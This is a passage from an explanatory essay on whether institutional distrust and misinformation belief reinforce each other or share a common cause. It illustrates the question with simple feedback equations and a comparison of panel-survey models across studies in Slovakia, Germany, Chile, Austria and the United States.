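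Browsing records leave out much of what people see inside apps, though. Science Feedback's fact-checkers estimated what share of posts about five contested topics, such as health and the war in Ukraine, were false or misleading, giving more weight to posts with more views. Their estimates were 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. These figures don't describe whole feeds. If a tenth of someone's TikTok viewing concerned those topics, about 2.5% of everything they watched would be misinformation. Half of the search terms used to find the posts, such as "climate scam", often appear in misleading posts, which probably pushed the estimates up.

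Misleading content from respected outlets may reach many more people than fake news. *Reexamining Misinformation* (Penn Engineering, 2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. One view of a post that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more than one view of an unflagged post that encouraged doubt about the vaccine. But so many more people saw the unflagged posts that their total effect was 46 times as large. One of the most viewed was a true newspaper story about a doctor who happened to die shortly after vaccination.

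Politicians reach large audiences too. In Scientific American, researchers behind the Facebook study cite Trump's repeated claims of election interference, which spread through social and traditional media. They argue that misinformation looks much more common and influential if the definition includes such statements and misleading mainstream headlines.

The wider definition answers the objection about quantity, but the theory then has to cover accurate stories like the one about the doctor, which a fact checker could not have rated false. Allen, Watts and Rand also measured willingness to be vaccinated, not trust. If paltering works as Tay and colleagues suggest, the misleading content that reaches the most people may be the kind least likely to make them distrust its source. Such content could still damage trust in health officials, because their reassurances would look wrong to anyone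 it had frightened.

The other answer to the objection is that a small average effect could come from a large effect on the few people who see the most false content. In the health study, a tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of the visits to low-credibility sites. If everyone did the same amount of health browsing, these sites would make up about 23% of that group's health visits and under 1% of everyone else's.

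Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, compared the beliefs of 1,194 Americans around the 2020 election. People who visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. After the researchers adjusted for how likely each person was to visit such sites, the figure fell to 4.2%. The adjusted figure was 12.6% for conservatives and close to zero for liberals, and among conservatives it grew slightly with each extra visit.

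That adjustment removed about three-quarters of the original link, which suggests that much of it came from who visits such sites. Lyons and his colleagues also found that people who already believed false health claims were more likely to encounter dubious health content. Some of the heaviest readers may therefore have lost their trust before they found the sites. Among conservatives in 2020, though, a sizeable link remained after the adjustment. Their candidate had lost and was claiming fraud, so they had reason to want the claim to be true and could hear it from him as well as from the websites.

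## The case that each feeds the other, or that something else drives both

Trump voters' trust in institutions dropped sharply between November and December 2020, and their trust in the news media fell most, according to poll figures that Boulianne and Humprecht cite. One explanation is that the voters believed stories of election fraud, came to distrust the newspapers that denied them, and then found the next fraud story easier to believe. Another is that Trump told his supporters that he had won and that the press was lying, and they believed him on both.

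Researchers often call distrust and false belief intertwined, without distinguishing a loop, in which each feeds the other, from a common cause that drives both. Reducing one would reduce the other in a loop, but not if a common cause drives both.

### The loop

Boulianne and Humprecht summarise an argument by Frischlich and Humprecht, who describe a self-reinforcing cycle. People who are sceptical of the media turn to content that deepens their doubts, and then become harder to reach with facts. Established outlets lose revenue when these readers leave, and could become less able to check their own reporting.

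Adamus and colleagues suggest that the cycle starts with disappointment in politicians. Disappointed people become more open to conspiracy beliefs, which make them more sceptical of democratic institutions, creating a "self-enhancing loop of distrust". In Jana's case, the mask scandal leads her to the video, the video persuades her that the ministry lies about autism, and she is then more ready to believe that the ministry also hides vaccine deaths.

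Thielmann adds that people revise weakly held views more easily than firm ones. Someone with moderate trust in the government may therefore lose more of it after hearing a conspiracy theory than someone whose trust is high. Thielmann thinks distrust and conspiracy belief influence each other, but accepts that the evidence is stronger for distrust leading to conspiracy belief than for the reverse.

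### Two equations

A simple model shows how much a loop of this kind adds. Let T be a person's trust and M the strength of her false beliefs, with one unit of each equal to roughly one SD:

T = u − aM

M = v − bT

Here u stands for every outside influence on trust, such as a scandal or an honest audit, and v for every outside influence on false belief, such as the videos a person's sister sends her. The number a is how far trust falls when false belief rises by one unit, and b is how far false belief falls when trust rises by one unit. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

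T = u − a(v − bT)

T − abT = u − av

T = (u − av) ÷ (1 − ab)

The same steps give M = (v − bu) ÷ (1 − ab).

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, with b larger to match Thielmann's reading of the evidence. If an audit clears Jana's ministry and raises u by one unit, her trust rises by 1, so her false belief falls by 0.3. That fall raises her trust by another 0.03, which lowers her false belief by a further 0.009, and so on. Each round is 3% as large as the one before, so the loop brings the total rise in trust to 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, only 3% more than the audit's direct effect.

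Taking down false posts lowers v, and better conduct by the ministry raises u. If v falls by one unit, false belief falls by about 1.03 and trust rises by 0.1 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.10. If u rises by one unit, trust rises by about 1.03 and false belief falls by 0.3 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.31. With these numbers, raising u by one unit increases trust ten times as much as lowering v by one unit does, but reduces false belief only about a third as much.

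The comparison leaves out cost, and removing posts may be much cheaper than reforming a ministry. It also leaves out any effect of false content on trust that doesn't depend on people believing the content. Forged evacuation notices can lower trust among people who believe none of them, so removing the forgeries would raise u as well as lower v.

### When a loop becomes a spiral

A loop runs away only if ab is 1 or more. At exactly 1, each round of change is as large as the last, so trust never settles, and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. The formula still gives a number, but repeated rounds will not lead to it, as Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015) point out in their paper on *backShift*, a method for estimating systems with feedback.

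If a is 0.1, b would have to reach 10 to start a spiral, meaning that a one-SD loss of trust would raise false belief by ten SD. A strong loop can still greatly amplify a loss of trust without starting a spiral. If a and b are both 0.9, the multiplier is about 5.3, so a scandal that first lowers trust by 0.1 SD eventually lowers it by about 0.53 SD.

Boulianne and Humprecht fitted a pair of equations like these to their four-country survey, using perceived exposure in place of belief. Each extra point of perceived exposure, on a four-point scale, raised trust in the news media by 0.165 points on a five-point scale, while each extra point of trust lowered perceived exposure by 0.118 points. Because the two effects have opposite signs, the loop shrinks an outside shock to trust by about 2%. However, perceived exposure is a poor guide to belief. In *A Downward Spiral?*, Valenzuela, Halpern and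 Araneda (2021) measured belief in false stories over three survey waves in Chile. They found only weak links with media trust and no evidence of a spiral.

The essay *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* gives general reasons why feedback loops rarely get out of control. Some correct themselves, as when a viewer gets bored of similar videos and clicks on something else. Effects also level off, because the tenth video changes a viewer's mind less than the first, and outside influences keep interrupting the loops. The essay also notes that some loops get out of control, and mentions the role of social media in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

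Two complications make a spiral more likely than the basic model implies. One is that a and b may vary with the level of trust. Thielmann describes a model by Herrera and Trombetta in which trust never recovers once it falls below a threshold, and power then alternates between traditional and populist politicians. If such a threshold exists, the effects of a small scandal fade, while a slightly larger one does permanent damage. An average multiplier for the whole population would not show this difference.

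Trust may also be part of several loops at once. Citizens who distrust the government might evade more tax, for example, which worsens public services and lowers trust again. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that loops which share a variable can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. In the simplest case, where the loops have only trust in common, a spiral starts when their products add up to 1. Four loops with products of 0.03 each add up to 0.12, well below that threshold. Four with products of 0.3 each add up to 1.2, and trust would keep falling until something outside the model stopped it.

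### Something else behind both

A common cause needs different equations. Let C be the outside factor, p its effect on trust and q its effect on false belief:

T = u − pC

M = v + qC

Trust and false belief no longer appear in each other's equations, so an audit that raises u raises trust without changing false belief.

Researchers could not distinguish the common-cause model from the loop with a single poll. If u and v vary equally and independently, the loop with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 produces a correlation of about −0.38 between trust and false belief. A common cause with p and q both at 0.62 produces the same correlation, but interventions would have different effects under the two models.

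| What changes | Result if there is a loop | Result if there is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| u rises by one unit | Trust +1.03, false belief −0.31 | Trust +1, false belief unchanged |
| v falls by one unit | Trust +0.10, false belief −1.03 | Trust unchanged, false belief −1 |
| C falls by one unit | Does not apply | Trust +0.62, false belief −0.62 |

Party loyalty is one factor that may drive both distrust and belief in misinformation. Boulianne and Humprecht cite an experiment by Jennings and Stroud in which Americans more readily believed a false Facebook story about Hillary Clinton or Trump if they opposed that candidate. Party also affects trust, which can reverse when power changes hands. Politicians can influence both trust and belief at the same time. In *Disrupting democracy*, a study of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Rossini, Mont'Alverne and Kalogeropoulos (2026) write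 that political elites systematically use false claims to undermine elections.

Because a leader's speech can itself be false content, this case is hard to classify as either a common cause or false content coming first. Suppose a supporter hears her candidate say that the count was rigged and that journalists are covering it up. Keeping the speech from her would have protected both her trust and her beliefs. But persuading her afterwards that the count was honest might not restore her trust in journalists, if she distrusts them only on the candidate's word. In that case, hearing the speech would be a cause of her distrust, but believing the fraud claim would not.

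**Economic hardship** looks like a weaker explanation. In the Slovak surveys by Adamus and colleagues, people's average sense of financial insecurity correlated at −0.22 with their average trust and at 0.24 with their average conspiracy belief. If hardship were the only connection between trust and belief, the two would correlate at −0.22 × 0.24, or about −0.05. The actual figure was −0.79. The surveys measured only financial insecurity, and a broader measure of hardship might explain more, but it would need much stronger correlations with both trust and belief to explain most of the relationship.

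In *Testing the socio-functional model*, Marques, Williams and colleagues looked directly for an effect of hardship on conspiracy belief. They followed 637 Australians for three months and 832 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for 11 months. People who felt less secure than others tended to believe more conspiracy theories, but when someone's insecurity rose, their conspiracy belief did not reliably rise afterwards.

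The researchers then asked 285 Australians to imagine living in a society where pay either kept up with the cost of living or fell behind. The group whose imagined pay fell behind felt much less secure, rating their insecurity at 4.36 out of 5, against 2.43 in the other group. Their trust in the Australian government was 2.77 against 2.86, and their conspiracy belief was 2.61 against 2.52, but both differences could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about real hardship. Imagining a fictional society for a few minutes is very different from falling behind on the rent, and the trust questions were about the real government, which had not treated the participants any differently.

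**A suspicious disposition** could in principle account for a correlation as large as −0.79. In three studies with 1,888 people, Thielmann and Hilbig found that populist attitudes and a general tendency to see conspiracies shared a strong core. They identified this core as a lasting distrust of other people and society, which they measured through traits such as cynicism and seeing the world as dangerous. One statement was "Most people would tell a lie if they could gain by it".

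To produce the −0.79 correlation alone, however, a factor would have to correlate at about 0.89 with both trust and false belief, positively with one and negatively with the other. At that strength, the "disposition" may be another name for the attitude that both questionnaires measure. A stable trait also cannot easily explain why trust has fallen over several decades, though it could explain why some people lost more of it than others. Thielmann told PsyPost, in *New research suggests populism and conspiracy mentality are both rooted in a fundamental disposition of distrust*, that the studies had not tested whether raising people's trust would reduce conspiracy beliefs.

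### Observations that would separate them

*Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Causal Models* (2020) calls inferring feedback loops from observational data "notoriously difficult—if not impossible", especially where hidden common causes may exist. The most direct solution is random assignment. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, explain that when an experimenter sets a variable at random, its usual causes no longer affect it. Any remaining link with another variable must come from its effect on that variable.

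To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need two experiments, one that raises trust in randomly chosen people and one that weakens a false belief. If distrust and false beliefs feed each other, changing either one should change the other, whereas if something else drives both, neither change should affect the other. Each intervention has to directly change only its target, which is hard to arrange. An audit report might restore Jana's trust by showing that the ministry paid a fair price for masks, but it would also correct any false belief she had about the price. A better test would be whether the report changes what she believes about vaccines.

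Even if both experiments succeeded, there could also be a common cause. If they estimated a at 0.1 and b at 0.3, the loop would explain a correlation of about −0.38, and a stronger correlation would point to a common cause or to overlapping questions. Most studies would be too small to detect the extra 0.03 that the loop returns to trust, because detecting a difference of 0.03 SD between two groups takes about 17,000 people in each.

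Panel surveys can help, but lasting differences between people are easy to misread. Adamus and colleagues found that these differences accounted for most of the link between trust and belief, and suggested that a "yet unrecognized driver" might be behind it. A feedback loop that had settled before the first survey would produce the same pattern, with people who distrust institutions and believe misinformation at one end, people who trust institutions and doubt misinformation at the other, and little movement between them. Even a loop far from spiralling could produce a strong correlation. If a and b were both 0.49, the correlation would be −0.79 and the multiplier only 1.3.

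Without random assignment, researchers have to find outside changes that affect trust and belief separately. The method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues needs at least three settings, such as three periods, in which the outside influences vary by different amounts while a and b stay the same. It also assumes that the shifts in trust and in belief are unrelated, which is false if, for example, a politician attacks the press and spreads a false story in the same week.

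Boulianne and Humprecht had a similar problem. To estimate the effect of perceived exposure on trust, they assumed that using Facebook affects people's trust only by changing how much misinformation they notice. That is doubtful, since Facebook users also see true complaints about the government. Their model had no equivalent variable that changes only trust, so its estimate of trust's effect on perceived exposure depends on assuming that the two have no hidden common cause.

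## What panel surveys show about the order of change

Researchers mostly fit one of two statistical models to panel surveys to find out whether distrust or false belief usually changes first. The same survey answers can point to a different order depending on the model.

### The cross-lagged panel model

The cross-lagged panel model is the older of the two. It predicts a person's answers at one survey wave from her answers at the wave before. Let T₁ and M₁ be her trust and false belief at one wave, and T₂ and M₂ the same measures at the next, each counted in SDs above or below the average person:

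T₂ = sT₁ − aM₁ + e

M₂ = rM₁ − bT₁ + f

Here s and r measure carry-over, which is how much of a person's distance from the average remains at the next wave. As in the loop equations, a is the effect of false belief on trust and b is the effect of trust on false belief, but each effect now appears one wave later. The terms e and f cover everything else that happened between waves.

Suppose a survey gives r = 0.8 and b = 0.2. If Jana starts with average false belief but trust one SD below average, the model predicts her false belief at the next wave will be 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × (−1), or 0.2 SD above average. Researchers compare b with a. If b is clearly larger, earlier distrust predicts later false belief better than earlier false belief predicts later distrust, which suggests distrust tends to come first.

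The carry-over terms stop Jana's low trust from getting the credit for false beliefs that she held all along, but they don't do so completely. Suppose that trust and false belief never affect each other. Each person has a usual level of both, fixed years ago, and these usual levels correlate at −0.79. They account for 80% of the variation in answers at any wave, and the rest comes from passing moods and careless ticks. Answers to the same question at two waves then correlate at 0.80, and trust at any wave correlates with false belief at any wave at −0.79 × 0.80, or about −0.63. From these correlations the older model gives:

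b = (0.63 − 0.80 × 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.21

The calculation for a is identical, so the model estimates a sizeable effect in each direction when neither exists. This happens because one set of answers is an imperfect guide to what Jana usually believes. Her low trust gives more information about her usual beliefs, so it helps predict next year's answers without causing them.

### The random-intercept model

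The random-intercept model tries to remove this problem by splitting each answer into a person's usual level and her deviation from it:

T₁ = K + t₁ and M₁ = L + m₁

K is her usual trust and L her usual false belief, and both stay the same at every wave. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations:

t₂ = st₁ − am₁ + e

m₂ = rm₁ − bt₁ + f

Suppose Jana's usual trust is one SD below average. If her trust is at that level when the survey starts, t₁ is zero, and the model predicts no change in her beliefs, however far her trust is below other people's. If the mask scandal has just pushed her trust down to 1.5 SD below average, t₁ is −0.5. With b = 0.2, the model predicts that her false belief at the next wave will be 0.1 SD above her usual level. In the invented survey where neither attitude affects the other, this model would correctly estimate a and b as zero.

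The method needs at least three survey waves, because two are too few to separate a person's usual level from a deviation. Researchers with only two waves have to use the older model or something like it.

Hamaker and colleagues introduced the random-intercept version of the cross-lagged panel model in 2015. According to Marques and colleagues' summary, they argued that the older model mixes lasting differences between people with changes within them, which makes its estimates hard or impossible to interpret. Marques and colleagues also list studies in which the older model linked COVID-19 conspiracy belief, in both directions, to powerlessness, psychological distress and reluctance to be vaccinated. When researchers applied the random-intercept model to the same surveys, the effects were much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

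The older model does address a legitimate question, whether people who trust institutions less than others go on to gain more false beliefs than others do. The newer model excludes lasting differences between people, some of which may themselves be effects. For example, distrust and false beliefs may have reinforced each other until both levelled off before the first survey.

The newer model also has less variation to analyze. In the three-month Australian survey by Marques and colleagues, only 14% to 15% of the variation in answers came from changes within people. A person's answers typically moved by about half a point on the seven-point scale of conspiracy belief, and some of that movement must be careless answering.

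These points are good reasons not to treat a null result from the random-intercept model as proof that trust and belief are unconnected. They give weaker support for using the older model to test which changes first, because that model can show an effect even when there is none.

### Wave spacing and omitted causes

Both models assume that effects take roughly as long as the gap between waves. Marques and colleagues warn that their monthly surveys could mislead if hardship changes beliefs much faster or more slowly than that. If a scandal raises false belief but half of the effect fades each month, only about 0.2% (0.5⁹) remains after nine months, and surveys nine months apart would miss it. Surveys three weeks apart would miss an effect that takes a year to build up. If Jana lost trust in November and started believing the autism story in December, surveys in October and the following July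 would record both changes but not which came first.

Omitted causes are a separate problem. The random-intercept model removes the influence of any constant trait, such as a suspicious temperament, if the trait's effect is also constant. It cannot remove the influence of something that changes between waves and causes both distrust and false belief. For example, a party leader who starts to campaign against vaccines might turn supporters against the ministry within a week, but against the vaccines only after months of repetition.

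### One Slovak survey, two analyses

Slovak researchers surveyed the same adults in October 2021, the summer of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Participants rated their trust in institutions such as the health ministry and the Slovak Academy of Sciences from 1 to 10, and their agreement with 18 unfounded claims about COVID-19 from 1 to 5. Some claims alleged plots, for example that somebody had planned COVID-19 long ago to cause unemployment. Others were plain falsehoods, such as the claim that injecting sodium chlorite, a bleaching chemical, works against the virus.

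Merva, Šrol and Čavojová (2025), in *Institutional Distrust*, applied the older model to these answers. They separated trust in the government from trust in experts, and conspiracy claims from pseudoscientific ones. Their published correlations imply roughly the following effects for conspiracy belief, in standard deviations, though rounding could move each figure by about 0.02.

| Interval | Institution | Earlier belief on later trust | Earlier trust on later belief |
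|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | Experts | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Experts | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 2021 to 2022 | Government | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Government | −0.14 | −0.08 |

Conspiracy belief predicted later distrust of experts more strongly than distrust of experts predicted later conspiracy belief. For the government, distrust was the stronger predictor between 2021 and 2022, but conspiracy belief was the stronger one between 2022 and 2023. Merva and colleagues found that all these differences were statistically significant, although the one for the government in 2022 to 2023 only barely was (p = 0.046). Pseudoscientific beliefs showed the same pattern for experts but no clear order for the government. Merva and colleagues concluded that distrust of experts was more a consequence of unfounded beliefs than a cause, and noted that this fits experiments by Pummerer and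 colleagues in which conspiracy theories lowered trust.

Merva and colleagues' model fitted the data poorly on one of three standard measures. They put this down to a known fault of that measure in small models, but their correlations suggest a further reason. If answers simply carried over from wave to wave, as the older model assumes, conspiracy belief in 2021 should correlate with conspiracy belief in 2023 at about 0.74. The actual correlation was 0.84, the same as between the 2021 and 2022 waves, which were nine months apart. This is what one would expect if people keep returning to their usual levels of belief.

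People's usual levels of belief and trust could also produce the finding about experts. Conspiracy belief, which Merva and colleagues measured with seven claims, correlated at 0.84 between 2021 and 2022. Trust in experts, measured with only two questions, correlated at 0.75. Suppose again that neither affects the other, usual levels explain 84% of the variation in belief and 75% of the variation in expert trust, and the two correlate at −0.60 at every pair of waves. The older model would then report an effect of −0.23 from earlier belief to later trust and −0.15 from earlier trust to later belief, so belief would seem to lead only because the survey measured it more steadily.

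The artefact doesn't explain the result for the government between 2021 and 2022. Conspiracy belief was again the steadier measure, so the artefact should have made belief appear to change first, but earlier trust was the better predictor. This is some evidence that distrust of the government came first in that period. A possible reason, mentioned by Merva and colleagues, is that the prime minister had resigned in March 2021 over a secret deal to buy Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, and the government's pandemic rules were often chaotic and abrupt.

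Adamus and colleagues analysed the same survey with both models, averaging trust across all the institutions and belief across all 18 claims. They had registered only the older model in advance. In that model, low trust predicted later belief, and belief predicted later distrust. In the random-intercept model, most of the link was between people's usual levels of trust and belief, which had a correlation of −0.79.

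People whose trust was below their own usual level in 2021 tended to have risen in conspiracy belief by 2022. Between 2022 and 2023 the order reversed, and a rise in conspiracy belief came before a fall in trust. Neither pattern appeared in the other interval. Merva and colleagues found the same sequence for the government, but the two analyses share the same participants, so the match is not independent confirmation.

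The evidence for this reversal is doubtful. Because the model also included financial insecurity, it had three variables and 12 cross-lagged paths over the two intervals. Five of the paths passed the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so the five are probably not all flukes. But an effect that passes the threshold in one interval and misses it in the next may be the same size in both. To show that the order changed, researchers would have to test the difference directly, as Merva and colleagues did.

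Adamus and colleagues say in their abstract that the random-intercept model does not corroborate the two-way pattern, but in their discussion they say both models show one. Each description has some support, because the sustained effects in both directions disappeared but one effect in each direction remained.

They also support a two-way link by citing a 2022 article by van Prooijen and colleagues, which they describe as a recent longitudinal study. The article appeared in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, a journal of short reviews, so it is better read as a summary of other people's research than as another panel survey.

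The sample shrank by half, from 1,838 people in 2021 to about 925 who answered every wave. Those who stayed were older and better educated, but Adamus and colleagues found that trust and conspiracy belief did not predict who left. Slovakia is also an unusual case because opposition politicians there spread conspiracy theories about vaccination. Loyalty to those politicians could have both lowered voters' trust in the government and raised false belief.

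### Hardship over time

In the Slovak survey, hardship did not lead to conspiracy belief through distrust, because insecurity did not predict later trust in the older model. The best-fitting chain ran from low trust to conspiracy belief to feeling more insecure, but the effect was tiny. Someone one standard deviation less trusting in 2021 would be about 0.015 standard deviations more insecure by 2023 through this route. The random-intercept model showed no complete chain in any order, although a rise in insecurity came before a rise in conspiracy belief between 2022 and 2023.

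Marques and colleagues also got different results from the two models. When they applied the older model to their three-month survey, rising insecurity was followed by rising conspiracy belief, as the hardship theory predicts, and an exploratory version showed the expected path through distrust. When they applied the random-intercept model to the same answers, neither insecurity nor conspiracy belief predicted the other.

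They had designed that survey to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so its null result doesn't rule out smaller ones. Their 11-month survey is more informative. Every month, participants reported how insecure they felt and whether they thought the cost-of-living crisis was a government plot to control the public. When someone's insecurity rose by one point on a five-point scale, belief in the plot a month later was 0.025 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.054. Even the top of that range is a small effect. Effects that build up over years could still exist, since a survey lasting less than a year would mostly count them as part of a person's usual level.

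### Belief in Germany and Chile

*Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice*, the German study by Zimmermann and Kohring, gives the clearest case for distrust coming first. Its three survey waves took place about two months before the 2017 election, shortly after the television debate, and just after election day. Each wave used a new set of six or seven recent false headlines.

Zimmermann and Kohring began with a cross-lagged model in which every variable could affect every later one, with controls such as age, education, political ideology and news use. The model fitted about as well when they removed the paths from belief to later trust, but significantly worse when they instead removed the paths from trust to later belief. In the version they kept, people one SD lower in media trust at the start believed the false headlines 0.11 SD more at the end, and people one SD lower in trust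 in politics believed them 0.13 SD more.

This is good evidence that trust helps predict which new falsehoods people will accept. It is weaker evidence that a loss of trust makes people accept them, because the model doesn't separate people's usual levels from changes in those levels. Boulianne and Humprecht's summary table of panel studies includes the simple correlations from this survey. Belief in the final set of headlines correlated at −0.36 with media trust at the start, −0.35 with trust in the middle, and −0.37 with trust at the end. If recent changes in trust were driving belief, recent trust should have been a noticeably better predictor than trust from two months earlier, but it was hardly better.

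Trust was probably measured more steadily than belief, which may have biased this result too, in the opposite direction from the Slovak one. Zimmermann and Kohring measured trust with the same questions each time and used a method that filters out random error. They measured belief with changing headlines and a short scale whose items were only moderately consistent with one another, especially at the start. Suppose that people's usual levels explain 90% of the variation in trust and 60% in belief, that trust and belief correlate at −0.30, and that neither affects the other. The older model would then show an effect of −0.13 from trust to later belief and only −0.03 from belief to later trust. These percentages are guesses, but they reproduce the German pattern without any causal effect. The controls for ideology and news use remove some lasting differences between people, though probably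 not all.

Zimmermann and Kohring admit that the gaps between waves may have been too short to detect some effects of false news on voting. The gaps may also have been too short to detect effects on trust, because an attitude to politicians that took ten years to form is unlikely to change much in three to five weeks.

A second German panel, reported in *The reciprocal effects of perceived accuracy and trust in news media* (Holtrup, 2023), found a similar order for trust in the news and judgements of its accuracy. Across two waves, trust in the media in general affected perceived accuracy, but perceived accuracy did not affect trust. The study measured acceptance of ordinary news rather than belief in falsehoods, and two waves cannot rule out lasting differences between people as an explanation.

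In Chile between 2017 and 2019, Valenzuela and colleagues instead found that people who believed more false stories at first had slightly lower trust in the news media later. Lower trust was in turn followed by slightly more false belief. The researchers did not find the opposite cycle, in which trust protects people from false beliefs and this strengthens their trust.

Boulianne and Humprecht report that false belief in 2017 correlated at −0.10 with media trust in 2018, which correlated at −0.14 with false belief in 2019. Even if both correlations were entirely causal, one standard deviation (SD) of extra false belief in 2017 would add only about 0.014 SD (0.10 × 0.14) to false belief in 2019 by lowering trust. Six of the nine correlations between trust and false belief were not statistically significant. The other three all involved trust measured in 2018, so something particular to that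 year's survey could explain them.

### Perceived exposure in Austria, recorded visits in the United States

Stubenvoll, Heiss and Matthes (2021) surveyed 559 Austrian social media users for *Media Trust Under Threat*, first in late August or early September 2017 and again in October, a week before the national election. They measured perceived exposure to misinformation rather than belief in it, asking participants how often in the past month they had seen political information on social media that turned out to be wrong when they looked into it.

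Each extra point of perceived exposure to misinformation, on a seven-point scale, predicted media trust 0.08 points lower about five weeks later. Someone one SD above average in perceived exposure would have about 0.1 SD less trust. The effect was clear only among people who correctly answered fewer than about three of eight quiz questions on the parties' positions. Stubenvoll and colleagues suggest that people who know little about politics find it harder to work out who is behind a falsehood, and so blame the media as a whole.

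Their paper reports this as perceived exposure lowering trust, not the reverse. But the estimate for the reverse path, from media trust to later perceived exposure, was also −0.07 or −0.08, depending on the controls. It was not statistically significant because its margin of error was larger. The survey is therefore weak evidence about order, though it suggests that feeling surrounded by falsehoods and distrusting the media are linked over time. Even that link is uncertain, since perceived exposure and media trust were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) when people answered both at the same time.

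Only *Misinformation in action*, by Ognyanova and colleagues, records which websites people visited. They surveyed 3,000 Americans before and after the 2018 midterm elections and asked them to install a browser extension in between. Just 227 agreed, and about half of those visited at least one site on a list of fake-news outlets. Visiting one predicted a 5% drop in trust in the media, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also predicted a 4% rise in trust in political institutions and an 8% rise for Congress. The margin of error on the media result runs from almost no drop to a drop of nearly half a point.

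In the raw averages, media trust was 2.5 both before and after the election among people who visited fake-news sites, and 2.2 both times among people who didn't. The decline appears only in a comparison of people with similar party loyalties, interest in politics and amount of news reading. This adjustment is reasonable because visitors also read about three times as many ordinary news pages, and heavy news readers tended to have more trust in the media afterwards. But the result then depends on choosing the right controls in a sample of 227 people.

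The averages also don't fit well with the idea that people turn to false news because they have lost faith in journalists, since visitors started out with slightly more trust in the media than non-visitors. Visitors may just read a lot of everything. To check whether the effect came from partisan news in general, Ognyanova and colleagues added visits to Fox News and Breitbart, a far-right site, to their model, and the estimates for fake news barely changed.

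### Does the choice of measure explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in how they define misinformation, how much time passed between survey waves, and whether they could separate lasting differences between people from changes within the same person.

| Study | Measure and country | Gap between waves | Separates usual levels? | Order reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merva and colleagues | Belief, Slovakia | 8 to 9 months | No | Belief before distrust of experts, mixed for government |
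| Adamus and colleagues | Belief, Slovakia | About 9 months | Yes, in one of two models | Distrust before belief in 2021–22, belief before distrust in 2022–23 |
| Zimmermann and Kohring | Belief, Germany | 3 to 5 weeks | No | Distrust before belief |
| Valenzuela and colleagues | Belief, Chile | About a year | Not reported in their summary | Weak link, belief before distrust and then more belief |
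| Stubenvoll and colleagues | Perceived exposure, Austria | About 5 weeks | No | Perceived exposure before lower media trust |
| Ognyanova and colleagues | Recorded visits, United States | About a month | No | Visits before lower media trust and higher political trust |

Boulianne and Humprecht concluded from their table, which does not include the Slovak studies, that the links are mostly weak and that the findings depend on which variable researchers treat as the cause. The table also includes a fourth kind of measure, from an earlier two-wave Chilean survey in which people reported whether they had shared any of ten false stories. Its link with media trust was negative but not significant.

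Belief in misinformation and perceived exposure to it probably behave differently, because people who believe a false claim don't count it as misinformation. If Jana's sister checks the autism video and finds it false, she counts it as misinformation she has seen, but Jana, who believed it, does not. Stubenvoll and colleagues argue that perceived exposure may predict trust better than actual exposure does, because people have to notice a deception, or think they have, before they become wary of its source. The video could therefore make both sisters more distrustful, Jana because she believes it and her sister because she found it false.

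Perceived exposure to misinformation can also be hard to distinguish from distrust. In *With time comes trust?*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2025) surveyed 1,742 people in the Netherlands five times over six months of the pandemic and found that respondents increasingly saw COVID-19 information as false or misleading. The researchers measured this perception by asking whether the information was accurate, honest and based on expert knowledge. A negative answer already expresses distrust, as does agreement with some conspiracy scales.

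Even so, the choice of measure explains only some of the disagreement. The two studies of exposure, one perceived and one recorded, both suggest that it is followed by slightly lower trust in the media, but neither gives good evidence against the reverse order. The four analyses that measure belief disagree, and two of them use the same survey. Their results vary with the model and the steadiness of the questions at least as closely as with the country or the institution. The steadier measure seemed to lead in both the German survey, where it was probably trust, and the Slovak results for experts, where it was belief.

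More waves would help separate usual levels from changes. *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, by Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen, uses 20 representative panel waves from the United States and Germany, but it studies how the use of traditional and social media relates to trust in government, not false belief.

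## What happens to false belief when institutions lose or regain trust

In a panel survey, trust changes for reasons researchers don't control, and those reasons may also be changing people's beliefs. A scandal is a better test if it breaks suddenly and for reasons unrelated to what people already thought about vaccines or elections, because a later rise in false belief is then easier to attribute to the lost trust.

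### Comparing changes

The strongest studies of this kind use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much an outcome changed in a group that an event affected with how much it changed in a group that it didn't affect. Suppose newspapers in the north of Jana's country cover the mask scandal for weeks, while newspapers in the south ignore it. Before and after the scandal, a pollster asks people in both regions whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. These are invented figures for the share who say yes:

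| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| South | 14% | 17% | +3 points |

Belief was 6 points higher in the north than in the south before the scandal and 12 points higher after it. It rose by 9 points in the north and by 3 points in the south, where there was no scandal, so the estimated effect of the scandal is the difference, 6 points.

The estimate is right only if belief in the north would also have risen by 3 points without the scandal. Researchers can check whether belief moved in parallel in the two regions in earlier years, but not whether it would have done so that year. If an anti-vaccine preacher toured the north in the same month, the estimate would wrongly include the preacher's effect. The method also misses any effect the scandal had on both regions equally. If southerners heard about the masks from relatives and became more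 suspicious too, subtracting the change in the south would remove that shared effect from the estimate.

### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

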